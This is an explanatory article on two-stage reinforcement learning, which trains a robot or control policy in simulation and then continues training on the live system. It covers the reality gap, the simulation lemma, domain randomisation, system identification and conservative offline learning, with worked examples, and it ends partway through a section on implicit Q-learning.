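# Two-stage reinforcement learning: starting a policy in simulation and finishing it on the live system

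## What is the reality gap, and why train in two stages?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the controller so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This takes many trials, and most of the early ones go badly. On a robot arm, in a heating plant or in a service with paying customers, bad trials waste money and time, and occasionally hurt someone. Engineers therefore often start the training somewhere harmless, usually in a computer simulation, and move the controller to the real system later. In two-stage reinforcement learning, the controller keeps improving after the move by learning from its own actions on the live system.

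### A gripper that fumbles

*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with a gripper, had to find a cube, grasp it and lift it to a goal position. The arm's controller solved this task in simulation. On the real arm, it found and reached the cube but often failed to grasp and lift it. The researchers attributed the failures mainly to the contact between gripper and cube, which the simulator did not model properly, and to differences between rendered and real images. They then let the controller keep learning on the real arm. After roughly ten minutes, including the time for resetting the robot and sending data over the internet, it succeeded almost every time.

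The *state* is the full situation at one moment, which in the arm example means where the arm and the cube are and how they are moving. The controller cannot access the state directly, so it works from an *observation*, here a 64-by-64-pixel greyscale image, the position of the gripper and the width of its opening. Its *action* consists of four numbers, three for how far to move the gripper along each axis and one for opening or closing the fingers. The *reward* measures progress in approaching the cube, lifting it and carrying it towards the goal. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions.

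Closing the fingers slightly off-centre may not reduce the next reward but may make the cube slip out a second later, so a policy that maximised only the next reward would do badly. Training therefore aims to maximise the *discounted return*, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of all rewards to come. The discount γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for this γ. The *value* of a state is the average return a given policy earns from that state.

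Many algorithms, including the one used on the Franka arm, train two networks. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates the long-run return of taking a particular action in a particular state and following the policy afterwards. The critic learns from stored *transitions*, each a record of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. For each transition, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate towards the reward plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next state. It then shifts the actor towards actions with high estimates. Errors in the critic therefore affect the actor, which learns a bad grasp if the critic overestimates that grasp's return.

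The *replay buffer* stores past transitions. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from all of them, including those gathered by earlier or quite different policies, while *on-policy* algorithms use only the current policy's experience and discard the rest. Discarding data hardly matters in a fast simulator, but a real arm moves in real time, so replacing that data is slow. As and colleagues chose an off-policy method, Soft Actor-Critic, because they estimate that reusing data often reduces the amount needed by a factor of ten.

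### A difference between worlds, and a difference in scores

The *reality gap*, or sim-to-real gap, is the difference between how a simulator or model responds to actions and how the real system responds. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the *performance gap*, the difference between a particular policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "sim-to-real gap" to mean the difference in scores.

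No simulator matches the world exactly, so the reality gap never closes, but a policy that tolerates the differences may lose almost no performance on the live system. A grasping policy, however, can lose a lot even if the simulator is excellent nearly everywhere, because grasping depends on the few millimetres where finger meets cube, and the simulator may be wrong there.

The drop on the Franka arm occurred with more than one algorithm. When As and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, a popular on-policy method, the two methods did equally well in simulation, but on the hardware both fell far short of what live learning later reached. A remote-controlled race car also did worse outside simulation. It parked successfully in the simulator but often overshot its goal on a real floor, because the simulator modelled skidding tyres poorly.

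### Where the differences come from

The most studied source of the gap is **dynamics**, meaning how the state changes in response to an action. Most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid and simplify contact, for instance by having surfaces touch at single points. Real materials give way under pressure, and friction changes with speed. Aljalbout and colleagues add less obvious causes, such as parts that wear and a battery whose voltage sags under load, so that the motors deliver less torque than they did in simulation. Measurement can correct wrong numbers in the simulator, but some errors come from mechanisms it leaves out. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the hypothetical example of a robot that opens an office drawer easily in simulation but stalls on the real one, which has a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks.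 Engineers have to add both to the model before they can tune their parameters.

**Sensing** also differs between simulation and reality. Depth cameras lose readings on shiny surfaces, and calibration drifts. Real sensor noise depends on distance, motion and lighting, whereas many simulators add the same bell-curve noise to every reading. Liu and colleagues extend the idea of a reality gap to software agents, which are language models that call other programs as tools. No simulator in the ordinary sense is involved, but there is a similar mismatch between training conditions and use. Developers often test such agents on tidy English requests, while real users write in many languages. In figures that Liu and colleagues cite, the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 in calling tools rose from 13.5 per cent with English requests to 28.5 per cent with Chinese ones. Typically, the model chose the correct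 tool but filled in a parameter in Chinese where the software expected English.

**Delay and actuation** are easy to overlook because their effects may not appear in the simulator at all. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, many simulators pause the physics while the policy computes an action. A real arm keeps moving in the meantime, so the command it receives is based on an outdated measurement. A policy that acts 10 to 50 times a second has 20 to 100 milliseconds between actions, so a lag of some tens of milliseconds can amount to a whole step. Many simulated motors also produce torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command, whereas real motors lag, gears have slack, and the firmware often contains filters and limits that the manufacturer does not let anyone inspect.

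A simulator with perfect physics can still prepare a policy for the wrong **workload**. *Physical AI* calls this a distribution gap, meaning that the training did not cover the starting conditions, objects or tasks that the system meets in use. The workload is weather and occupancy for a building, and the mix of network connections for a video service. As and colleagues created such a gap on purpose by narrowing the range of speed commands that a four-legged robot practised in simulation, so that the policy would have room to improve during live training. The robot's weak start on the real floor is therefore partly a result of that choice. With the full range of commands and 8,192 simulated copies training in parallel, the policy transferred well without any live learning.

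**Human behaviour** is perhaps the hardest to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated people usually follow preset motion patterns with a few basic reactions, and that a policy can learn to exploit these false assumptions. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) lists models of other road users among the places where simulation differs from reality. Unlike a coefficient of friction, people also change their behaviour in response to the policy.

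Finally, the scoring can be wrong. A simulated assembly task may count a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. Training on the live system with the same scoring would not fix this.

To tell these sources apart, *Physical AI* recommends replaying identical commands in the simulator and on the hardware. If the responses differ, the simulator's dynamics are wrong. If the responses agree and the failures cluster on unfamiliar objects or layouts, the problem is the workload.

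### An old warning

Roboticists worried about this problem long before deep learning. In 1992 Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs which work well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. *Noise and the reality gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) was an early description of the problem under its current name, and it tested Brooks's warning.

Their robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled cylinder less than six centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They used artificial evolution rather than reinforcement learning, breeding small neural-network controllers over many generations and favouring those that scored well. The robot had to avoid obstacles in one task and drive towards a lamp in the other. For each task, they ran evolution in a simulator five times without noise, five times with the noise level they had measured on the real robot, and five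 times with double that level. They then loaded the controllers onto the real Khepera and scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise scored best in both tasks, but the marks are subjective and the runs few, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. The individual failures are more instructive. One controller from the noiseless simulator had learned to turn exactly ninety degrees each time, which kept it circling the simulated arena indefinitely and earned it a high score. The real robot never turned exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off the circuit and, because the controller was blind on one side, hit things. Another controller, evolved under double noise, needed the extra noise to push both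 of its light sensors over a threshold at once. On the less noisy real robot, it jittered from side to side and barely approached the lamp.

Jakobi and colleagues concluded that simulating too much or too little noise allows whole classes of behaviour that score well in simulation but cannot work in reality. The conclusion also applies to reinforcement learning, because any search for a high simulated score will find whatever the simulator wrongly permits. One response is to vary the simulator during training, which is now called domain randomisation.

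### How a one per cent error grows

A simulator that is slightly wrong at each step can be badly wrong about the total reward, because each step starts where the last one ended. A standard result, the *simulation lemma*, bounds this error. Lobel and Parr (2024) trace it to Kearns and Singh (2002) in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

Take one fixed policy and run it in the simulator and in reality. Suppose that both give the same rewards, always between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, in every state, the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most e in *total variation*, which means that it puts at most a fraction e of the probability on the wrong outcomes. The lemma then says that the two values differ by no more than

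γe / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, this comes to 0.0099/0.0001 = 99. The largest possible value is 100, so a simulator that is 99 per cent right at each step comes with almost no guarantee about the long run.

The 99 comes from adding up the worst-case loss at every step. At a single step, the simulator misplaces 1 per cent of the probability. At worst, this replaces a future worth 100 with one worth nothing, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 100, or 0.99 after one step of discounting. The same loss applies at every step in the proof, and the discounted sum is a hundred times as large.

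Lobel and Parr showed that this counts too much. If each step misplaces a fresh 1 per cent, the proof has misplaced all of the probability after a hundred steps and goes on misplacing more. They track the overlap instead, the share of probability on which simulator and reality still agree. (Probabilists would call this a coupling argument.) Each step preserves at least 99 per cent of the overlap, so after t steps at least 0.99ᵗ remains, which is about 37 per cent after a hundred steps and never falls below zero. The rewards on the shared part are identical. On the remainder, the worst case is a loss of 1 per step. Adding this up with discounting gives

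1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)) = 1/(1 − 0.99) − 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 100 − 50.25 = 49.75

An error of half the scale is still large, and the bound can't be tightened, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches it exactly. In the gripper version of that case, the arm earns 1 for every step it holds the cube. It never drops the cube in the simulator, but in reality it drops it with probability 0.01 per step, and a dropped cube rolls permanently out of reach. The simulated value is 100 and the real value is 50.25. The error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9801, since every step carries an additional chance that the rewards stop permanently.

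Both figures are worst cases. The error in value reaches 49.75 only if the simulator is wrong in the state that matters, always in the harmful direction, and the arm cannot recover from a drop. If the arm can pick the cube up again, with a 10 per cent chance of success at each step in both the simulator and reality, the real value is about 91.7. The chance of dropping the cube is still 1 per cent, but the error falls from 49.75 to a little over 8. The lemma does not take into account whether mistakes are recoverable, which greatly affects the size of the error.

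The lemma applies to a policy fixed in advance, but training searches for whichever policy looks best in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that the best simulated policy can fall short of the best real one by up to twice the bound, or 99.5 out of 100 here. The bound doubles because the simulator can underrate a good policy and overrate a bad one, each by up to the full bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes the tightness result as a sign that progress has to come from training simulators towards a better objective, since sharper analysis could improve the bound very little.

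### Two stages, and the alternatives

In the *offline stage*, the policy learns from a simulator, a learned model or recorded data, without acting on the live system. This produces the *starting policy*, which keeps learning in the *live stage* from its own actions on the real system. The literature usually calls the live stage "online", which can be misleading. *When to Trust Your Simulator* (Niu, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses "online" for learning inside a simulator, because there too the policy gathers new data by acting.

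*Zero-shot transfer* means using the policy trained in simulation without training it further on the live system. When it works, it takes the fewest resources of any option, and it works more often than you would expect from the worst-case calculations. According to *Physical AI*, legged robots that learned to walk entirely in simulation now routinely work without any real-world training. Transfer is harder for tasks that involve handling objects, and typically uses some real data.

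*Offline reinforcement learning* on its own trains a policy on records of past operation, with no live learning afterwards. Niu and colleagues note that these records contain the true dynamics but cover only what earlier controllers happened to do, while a simulator lets the policy try anything, but under dynamics that are partly wrong. Their method trains on the records and the simulator at once and has no live stage, so it is not two-stage learning in the sense used here.

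A policy can also skip the first stage and learn from scratch on the real system. This avoids errors in the simulator, but every clumsy early attempt happens on real equipment. As and colleagues expect this to be "highly unsafe and time-consuming" in most cases.

The argument for two stages is that the policy can easily gain broad competence in simulation, and training on the real system can then correct it where the simulator was wrong. The correction has to cover only the states that the policy visits, which for the Franka arm meant a few centimetres around a cube. The idea is about as old as the term "reality gap". Jakobi and colleagues describe earlier work by Stefano Nolfi and others, in which controllers for the same Khepera robot transferred badly from simulation but became robust after a few more generations of evolution on the real robot.

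The live stage has its own drawbacks, though. In the experiments of As and colleagues, a person had to reset the robot after each attempt, and careless further training could erase what the policy had learned in simulation. Engineers can also use real data to correct the simulator and then train again, as in the drawer example, or mix it with simulated data from the start. *Physical AI* reports a study of a robot pushing objects across a table in which mixing worked better than training on simulated data first and real data afterwards. The study covered only one task and used modest datasets, but it is a fair reason not to assume that the two-stage order is best.

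## How does a simulator produce the starting policy?

The offline stage most often runs in a physics simulator, a program that computes step by step how motors, gravity and collisions move a set of bodies. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage in detail for TOCABI, a humanoid robot. TOCABI is 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms, so it cannot learn to walk by falling over. Its policy runs 125 times a second. Each time, it receives 47 numbers, including the joint angles, the tilt of the body and the requested speed, and outputs a command for each of the twelve leg joints.

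### Thousands of copies

The simulator ran 4,096 copies of TOCABI in parallel on graphics processors, all controlled by the same policy. Each attempt lasted up to 20 simulated seconds and ended early if the robot fell. After the copies had collected 24 steps each, or 98,304 in total, the PPO algorithm adjusted the networks and the copies continued with the new policy. Ten thousand such rounds produce about 983 million steps, which would take a single real robot 91 days of nonstop walking to collect.

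The reward was a weighted sum of 21 terms. The term for forward speed was

1.2 × exp(−(requested speed − actual speed)² / 0.15)

so a robot that matched the request earned 1.2 per step, and one that walked 0.2 metres per second too slowly earned about 0.92. Other terms rewarded an upright body and sensible foot placement. Several were penalties, for instance for wasted energy, jerky commands and landing with a force above 1,100 newtons. The penalties are there largely for the sake of the real robot, since a simulated gearbox never wears out and a policy can stamp and shake in simulation at no cost.

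During training, the critic also received information that the real robot can't measure well, such as its exact velocity and the height of the surrounding ground. This makes the critic's task easier and causes no problem if the robot only has to walk, because walking uses only the actor.

Training in simulation has become fast. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that, around 2021, moving both the physics and the learning onto one graphics processor made training 100 to 1,000 times faster, and the four-legged robot ANYmal then learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports training a humanoid in 15 minutes. Engineers can therefore retrain the policy each time they correct the simulator, which most of the methods below rely on.

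### Training for many worlds at once

*Domain randomisation* varies the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy can't come to depend on one exact friction or motor strength. The objective, as *Physical AI* writes it, is

maximise over θ: E[ J(π_θ; ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p

Here θ denotes the weights of the policy network π, ξ one set of simulator parameters, and p the distribution the engineers draw those sets from. J is the expected return of the policy in the simulator with parameters ξ, and E is the average over all the draws. Each of thousands of simulated copies gets its own random parameters, and an ordinary update over all the copies approximates this average.

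For TOCABI's standard randomised training, Cha and colleagues varied floor friction and the mass of each body part between 60 and 140 per cent of their normal values, motor strength by 20 per cent either way, and delay up to 10 milliseconds. They also shoved the robot at random. Camera-based tasks need variation in what the policy sees as well. In the manipulation experiments of *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), varying the camera position and table height helped far more than varying backgrounds or lighting, though combining them worked better still.

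Averaging over simulators can make the policy too cautious for the real system. Suppose that half of the simulated floors are grippy and half are slippery. Walking fast scores 100 on a grippy floor but 20 on a slippery one, where the robot falls, and walking slowly scores 70 on both. Fast walking then averages 60 and slow walking 70, so training produces a slow walker. If the real floor is grippy, the robot scores 30 points less than it would by walking fast, and more training in the same simulators won't change that. If only a quarter of the simulated floors were slippery, fast walking would average 80, and training would produce a fast walker. The policy therefore depends heavily on p, which engineers still choose largely by trial and error.

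Cha and colleagues measured this effect by training TOCABI with three sets of randomisation ranges and testing the policies in a second simulator. The error in forward speed was 0.201 metres per second with their preferred ranges, 0.265 with wider ones and 0.345 with narrower ones. On this robot, randomising too much increased the error, but randomising too little increased it more. The errors in sideways and turning speed hardly changed.

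A policy with some memory can avoid part of this performance loss, because its first few steps reveal whether the floor is slippery. He and Xu describe rapid motor adaptation, in which a small network estimates such hidden properties from the robot's recent movements within a fraction of a second. The policy's weights stay fixed on the real robot, so this is still zero-shot transfer and not a live stage. Another option is to start with narrow ranges of simulator settings and widen each one whenever the policy performs well enough, as OpenAI did for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. Other methods train for the simulators where the policy performs worst instead of for the average one. He and Xu consider this worthwhile when the real conditions are unknown and failure is expensive, but think it sacrifices performance needlessly otherwise.

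Randomisation can only vary what the simulator contains. Cha and colleagues trained some policies for TOCABI with standard randomisation and others with a small neural network that applied torques of up to 50 newton-metres to the simulated joints, depending on what the robot was doing. This network was untrained and got new random weights at the start of each attempt, so it produced a great variety of disturbances that no setting for mass or friction could imitate. They then fitted the real robot with different feet and extra batteries and had it walk on a soft gym mat six centimetres thick. Every policy trained with standard randomisation fell, while all those trained with the network stayed upright. On the ordinary laboratory floor, the two kinds of policy did about equally well.

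### Measuring the real machine

*System identification* means measuring how the real system responds and setting the simulator's parameters to match. Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *ONE PHASE IS ENOUGH*, describe a typical case with a Franka Research 3 arm. They commanded its seven joints to follow sine waves of changing frequency and recorded the positions and velocities. They then replayed the same commands in simulation and used a search algorithm to find the friction, effective motor inertia and joint controller gains that minimized the squared difference between the simulated and real recordings.

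Different parameters can explain the same recording. A forearm that accelerates slowly may be heavier than the simulator assumes, or its motor may be weaker. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) presents a method for choosing test movements that separate the effects of different parameters. On a real Booster K1 humanoid, the parameters found this way gave better predictions of movements not used in the fit.

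A good fit also has drawbacks. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein (2026) points out that simulators solve the same physics differently, so values fitted for one may be wrong for another, and a team that has spent months on fitting is effectively stuck with its simulator. Morgenstein also argues that a very faithful model can make learning harder, because the real hardware's limits restrict what the policy can try early on.

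System identification and randomisation work best together. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends identifying the important parameters first and then randomising around the remaining uncertainty. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses a version in which recorded data from the real system determine the distribution p. He and Xu give an early example from 2018, in which randomisation alone failed to get a four-legged robot walking outside the simulator. The robot walked there once the researchers had improved the motor model and randomised only what they still didn't know.

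### Correcting the simulator from its mistakes

Fitting parameters can't repair a simulator whose equations leave something out. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) corrected the simulator without working out what was missing. They first trained policies in simulation to copy athletic movements from videos of people. They then ran these policies on the real robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid 1.35 metres tall with 23 controlled joints, and recorded its states and actions with a motion-capture system.

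When they replayed a recorded action in the simulator from the same starting state, the simulated robot ended up somewhere else. They trained a second network, the *delta action model*, to remove this difference by altering the action. It takes the state s and the action a and outputs a correction Δ(s, a). Reinforcement learning rewards it for bringing the simulated robot close to the recorded next state and penalises large corrections. The corrected simulator is then

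next state = f(s, a + Δ(s, a))

where f is the original simulator. Suppose that the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones. The delta model learns to shrink the commands to the legs, and the simulated robot now fails to jump just as the real one does. The original policy then trains further in this corrected simulator and learns to cope with weak legs. The engineers leave the delta model out when they put the policy back on the robot, because the real motors are already weak.

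Gao and colleagues estimated that correcting all 23 joints would take more than 400 recorded movements, but the athletic motions overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. So the team settled for 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints, which have a mechanical linkage that simulators model poorly.

On the real robot, the average error in body position fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres during a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres during a one-legged celebration copied from the basketball player LeBron James, which was not among the recordings. These reductions of 18 and 30 per cent are well below the "up to 52.7%" in the paper's conclusion. They cover only two movements, and the only comparison on the real robot is with the uncorrected policy.

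The comparison with system identification used only simulators, with one called Genesis standing in for reality. On the hardest movements, the error was 129 millimetres with ASAP, 175 with no correction and 186 after system identification. On easy movements, system identification reduced the error nearly to ASAP's level. This is consistent with the idea that parameter fitting is adequate until a movement depends on something the parameters can't represent.

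Gao and colleagues call ASAP a two-stage framework, but both rounds of policy training happen in simulation. During training, the real robot only supplies recordings.

### Keeping a large model anchored to real data

*Vision-language-action models* are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually train them by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the models learn to reproduce the actions in human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning in a simulator could improve them further, but it may also cause them to lose the ability to handle real images.

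Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, tackle this with a method called RL-Co. They collected 20 to 50 demonstrations per task on a real Franka arm and generated 1,000 simulated ones from them. The model first learns to imitate both kinds. It then practises in the simulator by reinforcement learning, with the loss

L = L_RL + β · L_SFT(real demonstrations)

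Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce L. L_RL falls when the model earns more reward in simulation, and L_SFT rises when its actions on the real images differ more from the human demonstrator's. The coefficient β, which ranged from 0.01 to 1 depending on the model and task, sets how strongly the demonstrations constrain the model.

They tested two models on four tabletop tasks with the real arm. The average success rates were:

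| Model | Imitating real demonstrations | Imitating real and simulated demonstrations | RL-Co |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| π0.5 | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

The paper's headline gains of 24 and 20 points are relative to the middle column. The gains over real demonstrations alone are about twice as large. The gains vary by task. With π0.5, success at opening a drawer rose from 10 to 65 per cent, but success at pushing the cube named in the instruction rose only from 10 to 18 per cent. Each drawer figure comes from 20 attempts with a single trained model, so the percentages are rough.

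Shi and colleagues tested whether better simulated data, rather than reinforcement learning itself, could explain the improvement. On the drawer task, they had a model imitate attempts from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning, using about the same amount of simulation. The model succeeded 20 per cent of the time. The real demonstrations were just as necessary. When the task was to pick up an object and place it in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded 81.3 per cent of the time with the full method and 6.3 per cent when both stages used only simulated data.

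This kind of mixing can work even when simulated and real data look different. *Physical AI* reports a study of supervised co-training in which adding simulated data improved performance on real robots by 38 per cent on average, even though the best policies could distinguish simulated inputs from real ones.

RL-Co mainly saves human effort. Building the simulator took about one working day for all four tasks, and training on the drawer task ran unattended for nine and a half hours on two high-end processors. With 20 real demonstrations, the resulting policy beat a model that had imitated 200. Collecting 200 demonstrations takes about two working days. RL-Co has no live stage either, since all its trial and error happens in simulation.

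### The case against a live stage

If training in simulation is good enough, a live stage may be unnecessary. The best evidence for this comes from walking robots. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is the company's own account of training a humanoid robot entirely in simulation. Thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties practised on varied ground while being tripped and shoved, collecting years of experience in a few hours. The resulting network ran on ten real Figure 02 robots without adjustment.

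Zero-shot walking works partly because a conventional control loop on the robot measures the torque at the joints about a thousand times a second and corrects it towards what the policy commanded. This shields the policy from many motor errors. Figure gives no count of falls and no comparison with another controller, so its account shows that zero-shot walking is possible but not how reliable it is. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) compares a simulator-trained policy with the manufacturer's controller on a four-legged Unitree Go1. The policy followed speed commands about as well as the manufacturer's controller and recovered better from large disturbances.

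Marangola and colleagues study harder tasks, which involve cameras and grasping. Both methods they compare train entirely in simulation, although the paper's title refers to "phases". In the usual two-phase method, a teacher policy learns using the exact positions of all objects, and then a student policy that receives only camera images learns to imitate it. The student can fail because the teacher's actions depend on things the student can't see. Their alternative, DRIFT, trains the image-based policy directly by reinforcement learning. It processes the images with a network already trained on ordinary photographs and keeps that network's weights fixed, so training can't specialise it to the look of the simulator.

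Both methods got the same computing budget, and the researchers tested the resulting policies on a real Franka arm with no further training. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task | DRIFT, simulated | DRIFT, real | Teacher and student, simulated | Teacher and student, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 99.7 | 100 | 96.4 | 100 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 99.3 | 76.7 | 93.6 | 30.0 |
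| Inserting a peg with 2 mm clearance | 82.3 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 23.3 |

The figures for the real arm come from 20 attempts for the cube and 30 for each of the other tasks. They describe the best of three training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse. Even so, the table shows that simulated scores can be a poor guide to real performance, since methods a few points apart in simulation were more than 40 points apart on the real arm. The choice of image network mattered even more. With one alternative, peg insertion succeeded 73.4 per cent of the time in simulation and 3.3 per cent in reality.

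The cube result contrasts with that of As and colleagues, whose Franka arm needed live learning for much the same task. Marangola and colleagues used a different camera setup, sharper colour images and a pretrained image network, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. But it does suggest that some live stages make up for an offline stage that could have been better. However, a third of the peg insertions still failed after careful calibration, which would be far too many in a factory.

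### Why walking transfers better than folding cloth

Simulators work well for walking. The robot's body is rigid and its makers know its dimensions, the policy can work without a camera, and it usually has time to correct the next step after slightly misjudging one. Small errors in the simulator therefore tend not to accumulate.

Simulation errors matter more when a robot handles objects. He and Xu explain that the forces between touching surfaces are stiff, change very quickly and depend on fine surface texture that robot models don't record. With a clearance of two millimetres, a small error in friction or position can decide whether a peg slides in or jams. Soft materials are more difficult still, because a cloth can take an enormous number of shapes, many of them hidden from the camera, and its stiffness can't be seen. In one experiment they cite, a policy trained with randomised simulations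 succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on the easiest cloth task but only 40 per cent at folding a cloth diagonally. They conclude that more randomisation helps least here, and that transferring something other than a complete policy, such as a single flinging motion, helps more.

Vision adds a separate problem because a policy may react to simulated shadows or textures that differ from the real ones, even when the physics is right. Better rendering reduces this problem, but it doesn't correct errors in the physics, such as the wrong friction on the sides of a peg. He and Xu report that policies trained on simulated images reconstructed from photographs of the real scene succeeded 86 per cent of the time, against 97.5 per cent for policies trained on real data.

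### What the offline stage hands over

Zero-shot transfer needs only the actor. Engineers export its weights along with the settings that determine how its inputs and outputs are interpreted, such as the scaling of each sensor reading, the control frequency and the gains of the joint controllers. An actor trained with angles on one scale will fail immediately if it receives them on another.

A live stage can take over more of the training process:

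- The *critic* has learned the simulator's dynamics, so its estimates may be wrong exactly where reality differs. A critic that relied on information available only in simulation can't continue at all unless the real system can measure the same things.
- The *replay buffer* brings the simulated transitions, which the live stage can mix with real ones.
- The *optimiser state* consists of running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each network weight and uses to decide how far to move it. Without them, the first live updates can be too large or too small.
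- The *target network* is a slow-moving copy of the critic that many off-policy algorithms use to keep learning stable. After each update it becomes (1 − τ) times its old weights plus τ times the critic's, where τ is a small number.

As and colleagues carry over all of these, which they can do because they use an off-policy algorithm in both stages. PPO, still the standard choice for training in simulation, provides much less to carry over. It is on-policy, so it has no replay buffer to pass on, and its critic normally estimates the value of a state, not of each action in that state. An off-policy live stage that follows PPO therefore starts with a trained actor but must train a new critic.

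## What if there is no good simulator, only logged data or a learned model?

Good simulators of a particular heated house or power plant are rare, but its control system has often stored years of measurements and commands. Offline reinforcement learning can learn from these logs without a simulator, although they contain only the actions that an earlier controller or operator chose.

The simplest way to use logs is to imitate the operator, which produces a policy about as good as the operator. Offline reinforcement learning tries to learn a better one. If one recording runs from A to B and another from B to C, the critic can combine them, which is called *stitching*, and the policy can then travel from A to C even though no recording covers the whole route.

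### A value that does not exist

The critic's estimate for action a in state s is usually written Q(s, a). Training moves it towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state in the log and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. If the operator never tried a′ in that state, Q(s′, a′) is a guess. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that these guesses are so damaging because training pushes the policy towards actions with high estimates, so it favours the actions whose values the critic has overestimated.

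Suppose a state has ten untried actions, all with a true value of 0. The critic's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, which is about 1.54 on average even though the action's true value is 0.

The error also spreads, because each state's estimate becomes part of the target for the state before it. If every state has ten such actions and the critic makes fresh errors in each, the estimated value V settles where V = 1.54 + γV. With γ = 0.99, V is 154, although the true value is 0 everywhere.

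In a simulator or on a live system, the policy would try the overrated action and receive no reward, and the critic would correct its estimate. Offline training can't make this correction, and more recordings of the same operator add little information about actions the operator avoids. Kumar and colleagues also note that the critic trains only on recorded states, so during training the problem is confined to actions. Once the policy runs on the real system, it may also reach states that are not in the recordings.

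### Lowering the value of unseen actions

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), adds a penalty to the critic's training. The critic minimises

α · (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

The first part lowers the estimated values of actions drawn from a distribution μ, usually the current policy's choices, and raises those of actions in the log. The coefficient α sets the strength of this penalty. The second part is the ordinary squared error.

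If the critic is a simple table, the minimum for each action is

Q(s, a) = target − α · (μ(a)/b(a) − 1)

where b(a) is how often the operator took action a in that state. Suppose that α = 1 and that the operator opened a valve fully 10 per cent of the time, while the new policy would do so 90 per cent of the time. The ratio is 9, so the estimate for opening it fully drops by 8. The estimate for the alternative rises by about 0.9. An action that the policy takes exactly as often as the operator did keeps its value, so the penalty grows with the departure from the log.

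In a widely used version, μ gives the most weight to the actions with the highest estimates, and the first expectation becomes log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth approximation of the maximum. The penalty then falls mainly on the estimates that would mislead the policy. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is very unlikely to exceed its true value. The more data the log contains, the smaller α can be. In their experiments, CQL often earned two to five times the return of earlier offline methods.

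The drawback is that the penalty makes the estimates too pessimistic, because it also lowers them for good actions that are rare in the log. Later work has mostly tried to reduce this pessimism. Cal-QL, for instance, limits how far the penalty can lower the estimates. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) instead changes the target to include several consecutive recorded rewards before the critic's estimate. This draws the estimates towards what the operator earned. According to Kim and Oh, the resulting policy does at least as well as the operator, which earlier conservative methods could not guarantee.

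### Learning only from recorded actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the guesses altogether. Their method, IQL, trains an additional network V(s) to estimate the value of the better actions that the log contains for each state. Its loss is

|τ − 1(Q(s, a) < V(s))| · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

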